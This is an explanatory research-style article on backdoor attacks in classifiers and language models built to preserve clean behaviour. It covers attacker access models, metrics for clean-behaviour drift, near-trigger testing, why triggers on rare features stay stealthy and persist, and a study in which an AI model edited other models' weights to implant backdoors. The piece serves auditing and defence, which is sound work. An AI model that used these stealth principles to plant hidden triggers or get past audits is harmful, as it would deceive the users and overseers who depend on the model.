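# Backdoor attacks designed to leave a model's clean behavior unchanged

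## Backdoors and the side effects of implanting them

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that makes it produce an output of the attacker's choosing when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The model behaves normally on other inputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the idea its standard form with a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs if they carried a certain sticker. Researchers have since put backdoors into speech classifiers, text classifiers and large language models.

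Implanting a backdoor changes the model, and the change can also affect inputs without the trigger. Accuracy may drop, or the model may answer a few ordinary inputs differently, and an owner who looks closely may notice. Some attacks therefore try to limit these side effects. This involves a tradeoff, since the trigger may become weaker, the backdoor may fade sooner, or the attack may leave traces somewhere other than in the model's ordinary answers.

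### Models, training and the parts of a backdoor

A model, in this sense, is a function that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in those steps. Take a classifier that reads film reviews and labels each one positive or negative. For every review it computes two logits, which are raw scores, one per label. The softmax function then turns the logits $s_i$ into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to one:

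$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

If a review has a logit of 2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", the probability of "negative" is about 0.88. Adding the same number to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits. A language model converts logits to probabilities in the same way each time it picks the next token (a word or piece of a word), but over tens of thousands of possible tokens.

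Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient $g$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Each training step moves the weights slightly against the gradient, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning continues this process from an already trained model, usually with much less data.

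Suppose an attacker wants the review classifier to label every film review positive if it contains a certain rare word, such as an obscure botanical term. The rare word is the trigger. The payload is the behavior that the trigger switches on, which here is the label "positive" regardless of the reviewer's opinion of the film. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, used a similar example, in which the model labels all reviews that contain a particular name as positive.

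Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. For example, if an evaluator inserts the rare word into 1,000 negative reviews and the model labels 970 of them positive, the ASR is 97%. The test uses negative reviews because the clean model, meaning the model before the backdoor was implanted, already labels positive reviews as positive. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs, those without the trigger, that the model answers correctly. Collateral damage is any change in behavior on clean inputs caused by implanting the backdoor.

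The same terms apply to language models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Khilar then poisoned the models so that a short trigger phrase made them agree with the user instead. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate (ASR) near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88.

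### Why implanting a backdoor disturbs clean behavior

An attacker who could add parts to the model could implant a backdoor with little effect on its clean behavior. In the ideal design that Gu and colleagues describe, one network does the ordinary task, a second detects the trigger, and a final layer overrides the first network whenever the second does so. But the user normally specifies the architecture, so the attacker has to fit the trigger detector into the existing network just by finding suitable weights. The same weights must then both do the ordinary task and detect the trigger.

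Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe this as training one model for two conflicting tasks. A conventional multi-task model has shared lower layers and a separate output layer for each task, but a backdoored model has a single output layer for both. If a scathing review happens to contain the rare word, the correct output is "negative" for the main task and "positive" for the backdoor task, and no setting of the weights can satisfy both. They therefore require that a trigger that can occur in ordinary inputs occur in only a small part of them, since a backdoor triggered by a word as common as "film" would ruin the review classifier.

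The conflict can also reach reviews that have no trigger in them. Write $g_m$ for the gradient of the loss on the main task and $g_b$ for the gradient of the loss on the backdoor task. A small step that improves the backdoor, $-\eta\, g_b$, changes the main-task loss by approximately

$$-\eta\; g_m \cdot g_b$$

When the dot product $g_m \cdot g_b$ is zero, the step leaves the average clean loss unchanged to a first approximation. When it is negative, the two gradients conflict and the clean loss rises. How often this happens depends on how much the tasks rely on the same weights. *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (2024) treats the two tasks as largely independent but acknowledges that some weights influence both, so deleting weights to remove a backdoor can also hurt the main task. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), a more recent attack on speech classifiers, is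 based on the expectation that backdoor tasks will conflict with the clean task because poisoned inputs are hard to tell from clean ones. Its training procedure checks for a negative dot product and removes the conflicting part of the backdoor gradient.

A second cause of damage is a shortage of clean data. Mixing clean examples into the training protects the model's behavior on those examples and on others like them, but an attacker who starts from a downloaded model often has only a handful of clean examples. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this shortage in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*. They gave the attacker a small part of the original training data and fine-tuned trained clean models on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, with no special protection for clean behavior. The text models were versions of BERT, a pre-trained language model,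 and the image models were standard convolutional networks.

| Task | Clean data available to the attacker | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 64 sentences | 93.59% | 78.91% | 99.96% |
| SST-2 sentiment | 64 sentences | 92.32% | 87.61% | 99.77% |
| Tiny-ImageNet images | 640 images | 66.27% | 53.39% | 90.05% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 640 images | 94.72% | 93.58% | 97.63% |
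| CIFAR-10 images | full training set | 94.72% | 94.79% | 99.35% |

The IMDB row closely matches the running example. The trigger works on practically every review, and the classifier has lost nearly 15 points of accuracy on reviews without the trigger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the loss is about one point with 640 images and disappears with the full training set. Some of the damage in the upper rows may not come from the trigger, because fine-tuning on only 64 sentences can hurt a model by itself. The comparison is with the clean model, not with a model fine-tuned on the same sentences without poison.

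These are results from 2021 on models that are small by present standards. Khilar's language-model backdoors of 2026, which poison only a fraction of the fine-tuning examples and leave the rest honest, fit the bottom row of the table better than the top one: the trigger works and clean accuracy holds. So a backdoor does not have to cost accuracy. It tends to do so when the attacker lacks the data to hold everything else in place. (Average accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change, which is why researchers also measure the consistency of the two models input by input.)

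### Why an attacker cares about the damage

The simplest reason to preserve a model's clean behavior is that the owner tests the model before using it. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, a user sends a model out for training and accepts it only if its accuracy on a held-out validation set reaches a threshold. The threshold may come from the user's knowledge of the field, a simpler model trained in-house, or a service contract. Because the attacker does not have the validation set, they cannot tune the backdoored model until it just passes, so they have to preserve its clean behavior in general.

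*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) notes that if an attack lowers clean accuracy, the victim can detect a problem using only a validation set. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly observes that routine performance metrics usually catch poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks on fine-tuning, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) accordingly list normal performance on normal inputs among the attacker's objectives, along with a reliable trigger and durability (survival through later training).

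An accuracy test is still a weak defense. A fall in accuracy has many innocent explanations, so it can justify an investigation but can't establish that a model has a backdoor. A backdoor may also reduce accuracy very little. The street-sign classifier in *BadNets* lost less than one percentage point on clean images. A buyer learns almost nothing from a drop that small unless they know what an honestly trained model would have scored. An owner who has the clean model can run both models on the same inputs and look for disagreements. Many downloaded language models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so an auditor can compare the two, though legitimate fine-tuning will also have changed some answers.

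### Four kinds of access

How far an attacker can limit side effects depends on which part of the process they control. Published taxonomies divide this control differently. NIST distinguishes control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code. Li and colleagues distinguish training data, direct access to weights, the release of adapters (small files of extra weights that users attach to a model) and fine-tuning services that accept uploaded data. Side effects depend on who writes the loss function and who decides which weights change, so this section distinguishes four situations on that basis.

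The weakest attacker can only poison training data, by adding or altering examples. For instance, they might slip reviews that contain the rare word, all labeled positive, into a public collection. In some versions of the attack, they cannot choose the labels. The owner picks the architecture, the loss and the training procedure, and the attacker sees none of them. A customer who uploads poisoned examples to a fine-tuning service is in much the same position. This attacker's one advantage is that the owner supplies plenty of clean data. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, models trained on a poisoned version of ImageNet, a large image collection, matched the clean accuracy of models trained on clean data in every run.

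An attacker who runs the training can do far more. The malicious contractor of *BadNets* may change the data, change the training settings or set the weights directly, as long as the model has the user's architecture and meets the user's accuracy target. A contractor can also rewrite the loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied a more limited case, in which the attacker compromises only the code that computes the loss, perhaps through an open-source library. This attacker can add a backdoor term to the loss but never sees the data or the finished model. The right balance between the main task and the backdoor depends on both, so the attacker cannot choose it in advance, and the code has to compute it from the gradients during training. The attacker also cannot check afterwards how much damage the backdoor did.

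In the third situation, the attacker downloads a public model, edits its weights and publishes the altered copy. The attacker has the clean model as an exact standard for comparison and can choose which individual weights to change, but usually lacks the original training data. The small samples in Zhang and colleagues' experiment represent this lack of data. Full access to the weights does not guarantee a strong backdoor. When Li and colleagues tested published weight-editing attacks under uniform conditions, attacks that had succeeded on earlier language models were much less effective on current open ones.

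The fourth is federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays on many separate devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it with phones in mind, for tasks such as predicting the next word a user will type. In each round a server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back the resulting update, and the server averages the updates into a new joint model. With $m$ devices taking part, joint model $G$ and locally trained models $L_i$, the simplest version is

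$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G)$$

A malicious participant controls the data, the training and the update sent from their own device, but not the averaging or honest participants' behavior. If a hundred devices take part, one participant's change reaches the joint model at a hundredth of its size, and honest devices keep training afterwards. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker can overcome the dilution by manipulating the update itself. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker using this method needed to compromise only 8 of them for the payload to appear on half of the triggered inputs, compared with 400 for an attacker who only poisoned the participants' data.

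*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, follows earlier work in separating attacks on a participant's data from attacks on its training or its update. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) examines poisoned data alone, scattered among honest participants who fine-tune a language model together. When a tenth of the data carried the backdoor, the attack success rate passed 85% and performance on the main task held up. The 2018 figures are based on the number of participants and the 2026 figures on the number of examples, so they are not comparable measures of the attacker's effort.

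Most designs that limit collateral damage work in one of two ways. Some add a penalty to the loss that grows as the backdoored model's outputs or weights drift from those of the clean model. Others restrict which weights may change, or by how much. Both require control of the training or of the weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) likewise describes the attackers who add loss penalties as those who control the training and hand over a finished model. An attacker who can only poison data cannot use either method, because the owner's training procedure will change whatever weights reduce the owner's loss. Such an attacker can choose a rarer trigger or plant fewer examples, but the rest depends on the owner's clean data. A federated participant can apply penalties and restrictions to their own update but cannot enforce them on the joint model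 once the server combines that update with the others.

The threat a defender faces therefore depends on where the model came from. A company that trains its own classifier on scraped reviews, using code it trusts, has to worry about poisoned data. If it downloads the classifier or pays someone else to train it, it also has to worry about an attacker who could measure the backdoor's side effects and try to reduce them.

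## What it means for clean behavior to be unchanged

The claim that a backdoor leaves clean behavior unchanged can mean that the backdoored model matches the clean model's average accuracy, gives the same answer to each clean input, assigns the same probabilities to the possible answers, or behaves normally on inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, so each needs its own test.

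### Average accuracy and individual answers

Average accuracy is the easiest standard to check, because the tester needs only a labeled test set and the clean model's score. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested their backdoored models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Most came within 0.05 of the clean model's accuracy of 0.46.

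Suppose the clean review classifier and the backdoored one each make errors on 50 of 1,000 reviews, so both have an accuracy of 95%. If the errors fall on the same 50 reviews, the two models agree on every review. If none of the errors overlap, the backdoored model gets 50 reviews wrong that the clean model got right, and 50 right that the clean model got wrong, so the two models disagree on 100 reviews even though their accuracy is the same.

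Two models can have the same accuracy but get different inputs right. If both are 95% accurate, this can happen on at most 10% of inputs, with 5% that only the first model gets right and 5% that only the second does. The limit is higher for less accurate models. Two models that both score 0.46 on an exam could in principle differ on 92% of the questions, with 46% lost and 46% gained. A difference that large is unlikely, but equal average scores don't rule it out. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes from one wrong answer to another.

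Zhang and colleagues call agreement on averages global consistency and agreement on each input instance-wise consistency. One of their instance-wise measures is the Pearson correlation between the two models' correctness. Each model scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the correlation $r$ shows how closely the two lists of scores match. If both models have the same error rate $e$, and a share $d$ of inputs changes between right and wrong, the correlation works out to

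$$r = 1 - \frac{d}{2e(1-e)}$$

In the example above, $e$ is 0.05. If all the errors coincide, $r$ is 1. If half of them coincide, $d$ is 0.05 and $r$ falls to 0.47. If none coincide, $r$ is about −0.05. So when errors are rare, the correlation drops quickly even if only a few inputs have changed.

With this formula, we can estimate how many predictions changed in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, where overall accuracy stayed nearly the same. They fine-tuned an image classifier on the full CIFAR-10 training set plus poisoned images. Its accuracy changed by only 0.07 percentage points, but its correlation with the clean model was 0.739, which implies that about 2.6% of the test images had changed between right and wrong. A backdoored model that they trained from random starting weights also had nearly the same accuracy, 94.74%, but its correlation was 0.547, which implies that about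 4.5% of the images changed. The backdoor doesn't explain all of these changes, since two clean networks trained from different starting weights also disagree on some images.

The film-review classifier that lost 15 points of accuracy had a correlation of 0.350 with its clean version. Adjusted for the unequal error rates, the calculation implies that its answers changed on about 18% of reviews, with about 16% of all reviews going from right to wrong and less than 2% from wrong to right. The drop in average accuracy therefore reflected most of the damage. Average accuracy is more misleading when it barely changes, because a tester may then stop looking for damage.

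### Probabilities behind the answers

A model can also keep all its answers and become more or less sure of them. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues compare the two models' outputs before the final choice of a label. Write $p_i$ and $s_i$ for the clean model's probability and logit for class $i$, and $p_i^*$ and $s_i^*$ for the backdoored model's. Three of their measures, each averaged over the clean inputs in the reference set, are

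$$\text{probability distance} = \sum_i (p_i^* - p_i)^2$$

$$\text{logit distance} = \sum_i (s_i^* - s_i)^2$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_i^*}$$

Take a review to which the clean classifier gives a probability of 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative", and suppose the backdoored one gives 0.8 and 0.2. The label is still "positive". The probability distance is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, and the KL divergence is

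$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.106 - 0.069 = 0.037$$

When the clean model is close to undecided, a backdoored model can give a different answer even if the KL divergence between their outputs is low. For example, a shift in label probabilities from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) changes the predicted label, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0008 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The two models can also give the same answer when the divergence is high.

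KL divergence depends on which model comes first. In the 0.9 example, swapping the two models gives 0.044 instead of 0.037. With the clean model first, as here, the value becomes very large if the backdoored model gives almost no probability to something the clean model considers likely. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each model with the average of the two, $m = (p + p^*)/2$:

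$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and can never exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats. In the example it is about 0.010. Zhang and colleagues report figures under this name as high as 1.598, so these can't be standard Jensen-Shannon values. Their printed formula repeats the same KL term, and the figures are probably averages of the KL divergence in the two directions. They can still be used to rank the methods within that paper, but not to compare them with Jensen-Shannon values from elsewhere.

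Logit distance is the strictest of these measures, and sometimes it is too strict. Adding 5 to both logits of the review classifier produces a logit distance of 50 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. But a logit distance of zero guarantees identical probabilities, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues also use logit distance as a training penalty.

### Measures for language models

Because a language model gives new probabilities for every next token, evaluators compute the KL divergence at each position in a text and take the average. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, defines the divergence on prompt $i$, which has $T_i$ positions, as

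$$K_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \mathrm{KL}(p_{i,t}\,\|\,q_{i,t})$$

where $p_{i,t}$ and $q_{i,t}$ are the clean and the modified model's probabilities for the next token at position $t$. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. It corresponds to equal answers in a classifier, and KL divergence to equal probabilities.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the actual next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Like accuracy, perplexity scores one model at a time against a text, so an evaluator has to compare two models by their scores. Equal scores mean only that the models predict the text equally well on average, and their individual predictions can still differ.

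Tanveer changed the weights of several open language models so that a trigger would make them output a fixed short string, then compared six of the modified models with their clean versions on eight prompts.

| Model | Payload appeared when tested | Mean KL (nats) | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | yes | 0.000015 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | no | 0.0025 | 98.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | no | 0.124 | 90.8% |
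| Llama-3.2-3B | yes | 0.133 | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | no | 0.224 | 83.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | yes | 4.678 | 80% |

The result for Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, is the closest to unchanged behavior. The modified copy differs from the clean one in 6,092 parameters, or about 0.0002% of the total. The mean KL divergence was $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ nats, the highest average on any one prompt was about $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$, and the two models ranked the same token first at every position. The payload still appeared when Tanveer tested the trigger. (The few changes that Tanveer made were nonetheless conspicuous in a direct comparison of the weights.)

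The other rows suggest that Phi-2's result may not generalize. Three models produced the payload, and only Phi-2 had low divergence. The DeepSeek model had the next-lowest divergence, but its backdoor didn't work, and a failed attack can easily have few side effects.

The Phi-4-mini results show why one measure is not enough. The model's perplexity on the eight prompts rose from about 33 to about 10,900, so it had become extremely bad at predicting ordinary text. Yet it agreed with the clean model on the top token at 80% of positions. Top-1 agreement counts slight and severe errors equally, while KL divergence and perplexity increase sharply when errors are severe.

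A low average across prompts can also hide high drift on one of them. Tanveer counts drift as low only if every prompt averages below 0.01 nats. The DeepSeek model's mean over all eight prompts was a quarter of that, but it failed the criterion, so at least one prompt must have averaged 0.01 nats or more.

### How much clean models differ from each other

Whether a divergence of $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ nats is small depends on how far two clean models normally diverge. Tanveer compared two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on the same text with the same configuration. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Their KL divergence averaged 0.0566 nats, about 3,770 times the Phi-2 figure, and ranged from 0.030 to 0.103 on individual prompts.

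Tanveer warns that this is not a calibrated noise floor for Phi-2, meaning a tested estimate of how much divergence is normal for that model. The warning is justified because the comparison rests on a single pair of models, each with less than a twentieth of Phi-2's parameters. Both copies of GPT-2 had also gone through a full round of fine-tuning, which changes weights throughout a model, whereas the Phi-2 backdoor changed only 6,092 numbers. The divergence between the two copies is therefore a lenient standard for such a small edit.

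A backdoored copy of GPT-2 diverged from the clean model by 0.926 nats, about 16 times as much as the two clean copies diverged from each other. The 0.926 figure comes from an archived summary, not from Tanveer's main measurements. But ordinary fine-tuning moved GPT-2 almost as far from its starting point, by 0.862 nats. An auditor who found a divergence of that size could conclude that someone had trained the model further, but not that they had added a backdoor.

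The right standard depends on what the publisher claims about the model. If the publisher presents it as an exact copy of a public model, the auditor should allow no variation beyond arithmetic rounding. Even a difference of $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ nats would then need an explanation, and comparing the two files would reveal the change without any prompts. If the publisher says the model has had honest fine-tuning, the auditor needs several clean models with the same starting point and similar training, all measured on the same prompts. A fixed threshold can't replace this comparison, because the two clean GPT-2 copies differed by more than Tanveer's limit of 0.01 nats on every prompt. A rule based on that limit would accept the backdoored Phi-2 and reject an honest retraining of GPT-2.

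### What a small reference set cannot show

The Phi-2 figures come from eight fixed prompts. Suppose that the backdoor had visibly changed the model's behavior on a share $r$ of all clean prompts. If a tester picks $n$ prompts at random, the chance of missing every affected one is

$$(1 - r)^n$$

If the backdoored and clean models disagree on a fraction $r = 0.31$ of all prompts, the chance that they agree on eight random prompts is about 5%. Perfect agreement on eight random prompts is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with disagreement on almost a third of all prompts. Perfect agreement on 1,000 prompts lowers the upper limit on the disagreement rate to about 0.3%, and roughly 3,000 prompts are needed to lower it to 0.1%. The many token positions within each prompt don't count as independent tests, because they belong to the same passage of text.

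Even this calculation assumes a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. Fixed prompts are not a random sample, and a large collection from one source may leave out whole kinds of text. A very low KL divergence on a few passages makes a broad disturbance less likely, since most changes that affect the whole model would show up in almost any text. It is much weaker evidence against a disturbance confined to particular words, topics or formats. Backdoors are designed to be confined in this way, so their side effects may be too.

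The measurement also covers only next-token predictions. The evaluator supplies the correct text up to each position, and the models never continue from their own output. When a language model writes an answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single different token early on can change the rest of the answer. Tanveer therefore does not claim that the two versions of Phi-2 give identical complete answers or perform equally well on tasks.

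### Inputs that resemble the trigger

A review that misspells the attacker's rare botanical word or names a related plant is a clean input, because it lacks the exact trigger. Ordinary test sets contain almost no such reviews, so a backdoored classifier can do well on every measure described so far and still misfire on them. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which the payload appears. Evaluators build near-trigger controls, which are clean inputs with strings close to the trigger, to measure this rate where misfires are most likely.

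Liu, Xu and colleagues (*Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, 2026) built such controls to test 18 edited copies of three small open language models. Another language model had written the backdoor into the copies. The models classified film reviews from IMDb and business reviews from Yelp, and the backdoor was supposed to turn "positive" into "negative" when a certain symbol stood alone at a certain place in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested each review in six versions: one without the symbol, one with the exact trigger, one with the symbol in the middle of the review, and three with a slightly longer string in the trigger's usual place. A model that reacts to the symbol anywhere, or to any string that begins with it, would fail these controls.

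For each version $c$ and each true label $y$, they computed the change in the error rate:

$$\Delta e_{c,y} = \frac{1}{|D_y|}\sum_{i \in D_y}\left(w_i^* - w_i\right)$$

Here $D_y$ is the set of reviews with label $y$, $w_i$ is 1 if the clean model misclassifies review $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i^*$ is the same for the edited model. A clean classifier already labels some positive reviews negative, and subtracting its errors keeps those mistakes from counting as false triggers.

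The first attempts at each backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 67% to 90% on the development reviews and raised the error rate on the worst near-trigger control by 25 to 55 percentage points. The models had learned to react to a family of similar strings, which a test with only the exact trigger would not have revealed. After several revisions, the average ASR reached 99.2%, and the worst rise in errors on the near-trigger controls averaged 3.7 points on the kind of review used for editing.

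General tests did little to reveal these misfires. On average, the finished backdoors raised perplexity on a standard text collection by 0.43% and moved the mean score on seven multiple-choice tests by 0.07 points. In one model, SmolLM3, an edit aimed at review labels also changed how the model formatted its math answers. It lost 2.41 points on a set of math problems under strict scoring, but only 0.20 points when the scoring accepted the right number in any format. In most of the lost cases, the model still reached the right number but left out the required answer marker.

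Liu and colleagues count errors separately for positive and negative reviews because changes in the two error rates can cancel out. On clean reviews from the domain not used for editing, the edited Llama-3.2 models' error rate rose by 0.73 points on positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points on negative ones. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, even though an average of 46.5 predictions changed in each set of about 4,100 reviews.

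Separate error rates for the two labels show more than overall accuracy does, but they are still net figures. With about 2,050 reviews per label, the two shifts mean about 15 more errors on one label and 11 fewer on the other, which accounts for 26 changes. The remaining 20 or so changes canceled out within one label or between the models being averaged. To find out how many answers changed, an evaluator has to compare them review by review and record the direction of each change.

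Near-trigger tests also need enough reviews. Liu and colleagues accepted an edit only if it passed a check on 256 reviews, in which the error rate on near-triggers could rise by at most 10 points for either label. One edited Llama model passed, but its near-trigger error rate rose by 11.00 points on the full set of 4,090 Yelp reviews. With 128 reviews per label, each review changes the error rate by 0.8 points, and the sampling error around a rate of 10% is between 2 and 3 points. The editor could also revise a backdoor and repeat the check, which made passing by chance more likely.

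The false trigger rate also depends on the kind of text used for testing. Backdoors that the editor had developed on IMDb reviews stayed within every limit on Yelp reviews in all nine cases. Those developed on Yelp reviews, which are shorter and more uniform, misfired more often on IMDb reviews, where the worst rise in near-trigger errors averaged between 8.75 and 10.50 points, depending on the model. An evaluator who tests only on the kind of text the attacker used will therefore tend to underestimate the false trigger rate.

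## Why a trigger can be learned with little effect on clean inputs

Misfires on near-trigger inputs suggest a general argument that a backdoor has to disturb clean behavior. The argument has three premises:

1. A backdoor must change the model's outputs on triggered inputs.
2. Triggered inputs share features with clean inputs. (A feature is any property of an input that the model responds to, such as a word in a review or an edge in an image.)
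3. If the model responds differently to a shared feature, its outputs on clean inputs change too.

A backdoor is meant to change the model's output on every triggered input, except where the clean model already gives the attacker's answer. A triggered input still shares almost all its features with clean ones, as when a rare botanical word is added to a scathing film review. If training raised the weight on a shared word such as "acting", the classifier would rate every review that mentions acting more favorably.

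Training can change a model's output on a triggered review without changing a feature that clean reviews share. The triggered review contains a botanical word that almost no clean review contains. If training attaches the whole change to that word, clean reviews without it keep their old outputs. The effect on clean inputs therefore depends on how much they use the feature that the trigger relies on.

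In the best case for the attacker, the model gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present and the clean model's answer otherwise. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) gives a bound for this ideal model. It concerns classifiers of molecules, but the reasoning applies to any classifier:

$$E_{\text{backdoored}} \le E_{\text{clean}} + \Pr(\text{trigger present and payload is the wrong answer})$$

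Here $E$ is the error rate on ordinary data, including the few inputs in which the trigger occurs by chance. New errors can arise only when the trigger is present and the payload is the wrong answer, because the two models agree when the trigger is absent, and the backdoored model is right when the trigger is present and the payload is correct. If the botanical word occurs in 2 of every 10,000 film reviews, and one of those two is negative, the error rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points. This bound applies to an ideal rule, which training may not find.

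### A linear example

Suppose the review classifier is linear, so it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The sum is the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative", and the classifier predicts "positive" if the sum is above zero. One feature, $x$, measures botanical vocabulary. On clean reviews, $x$ averages zero with standard deviation $s$, and its weight in the clean model is zero.

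The trigger sets $x$ to 3. The attacker wants this to raise the logit by 6, which would take a review from about a 5% probability of "positive" to about 95%, so the weight on $x$ has to be 2. On a clean review, the same weight changes the logit by $2x$, which is typically about $2s$, where $s$ is the typical size of $x$ on clean reviews.

| | $s = 0.1$ | $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the backdoor needs | 2 | 2 |
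| Typical shift in a clean logit | 0.2 | 2 |
| Probability of "positive" for a review that had 73%, after a typical downward shift | 69% | 27% |
| Clean reviews that get at least half the trigger's effect, if $x$ is normally distributed | practically none | 6.7% |

The weight change is the same in both columns, so its size doesn't indicate how much damage it does. For a trigger of strength $t$, the typical clean shift is $6s/t$. Doubling the trigger's strength therefore helps the attacker as much as halving $s$, since either one halves the shift. The last row also shows that when clean inputs vary widely along the trigger's feature, some come close to the trigger by chance, which causes false triggers.

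Because $x$ averages zero, upward and downward shifts tend to cancel, so average accuracy may hardly change.

When $s$ is exactly zero, the side effects vanish. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a linear model trained on clean data plus one poisoned example. If clean inputs have zero mean and zero variance in the direction of the poisoned example, the best poisoned classifier gives the same outputs on clean inputs as the best clean one. The proof splits the weights into a part along that direction and one at right angles to it. Clean inputs have no component in that direction, so only the second part affects them, and the poisoned example has no influence on that part. To test this, Peinemann and colleagues added an extra feature to several datasets and set it to zero on every clean input.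 On 100 random test inputs, the clean and poisoned models' predictions matched to two decimal places in every setting.

Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum found that a backdoor requires a model with the capacity to memorize more than its ordinary task demands, according to Peinemann and colleagues. A linear model has this capacity when clean data vary in fewer directions than the model has weights, which leaves at least one direction free for the trigger.

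### Forgetting and weight decay

The same feature affects how long the backdoor lasts. Suppose the owner continues training on clean reviews with the logistic loss, the standard loss for two-class problems. One review contributes a gradient of $(p - y)\,x$ on the backdoor weight, where $p$ is the model's probability of "positive" and $y$ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. Since $p - y$ is never larger than 1 in size, the typical gradient is at most about $s$. Most of these small pushes cancel if botanical vocabulary has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion. What remains is an average gradient that pulls the weight $w$ back toward zero, of roughly

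$$w\,p(1-p)\,s^2$$

Reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.1 makes individual pushes ten times weaker and the average pull a hundred times weaker. A trigger on a rarely used feature therefore has few side effects and fades slowly. Neurotoxin, an attack on federated learning, relies on this by confining its changes to weights that honest participants' training rarely moves. Khilar's results are consistent with slow forgetting. In 17 backdoored language models, the average ASR was 0.99 after one further pass of training on clean data. But one pass is a mild test, and the result doesn't show that the backdoors persisted because their triggers used rare features.

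Weight decay works differently. Many training procedures shrink every weight by a small fraction at each step, whether or not the data use it. With a decay coefficient $\lambda$ and step size $\eta$, the average update becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left[\,p(1-p)\,s^2 + \lambda\,\right]w$$

If the model is typically 90% sure of its answers, $p(1-p)$ is 0.09. With $s = 0.1$, the clean data contribute 0.0009 to the bracket. A decay coefficient of 0.01 contributes about eleven times as much, so weight decay causes most of the forgetting on a rare feature. The trigger can fail before $w$ reaches zero. A negative review with a logit of −3 stays negative despite the trigger once $w$ falls below 1, half its original value.

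The loss that Peinemann and colleagues analyze includes weight decay. For a direction that clean data never use, they calculate how large the poisoned example must be to maintain the weight on that direction despite the decay. If the owner later trains without that example, the decay shrinks the weight toward zero.

### A backdoored solution near the clean weights

The linear example follows one weight. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues analyzed what happens to all of a model's weights when an attacker fine-tunes it on clean data mixed with poisoned examples. At the clean weights, the gradient of the clean loss is zero, because training has already reached a minimum there. The gradient of the backdoor loss, $g^*$, is not zero. If the weights move by $\delta$, the clean gradient changes from zero to about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply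 the clean loss curves in each direction. Training on the mixture settles where the two gradients balance. With $\rho$ poisoned examples for every clean one, this means $H\delta + \rho g^* = 0$, so

$$\delta \approx -\rho\, H^{-1} g^*$$

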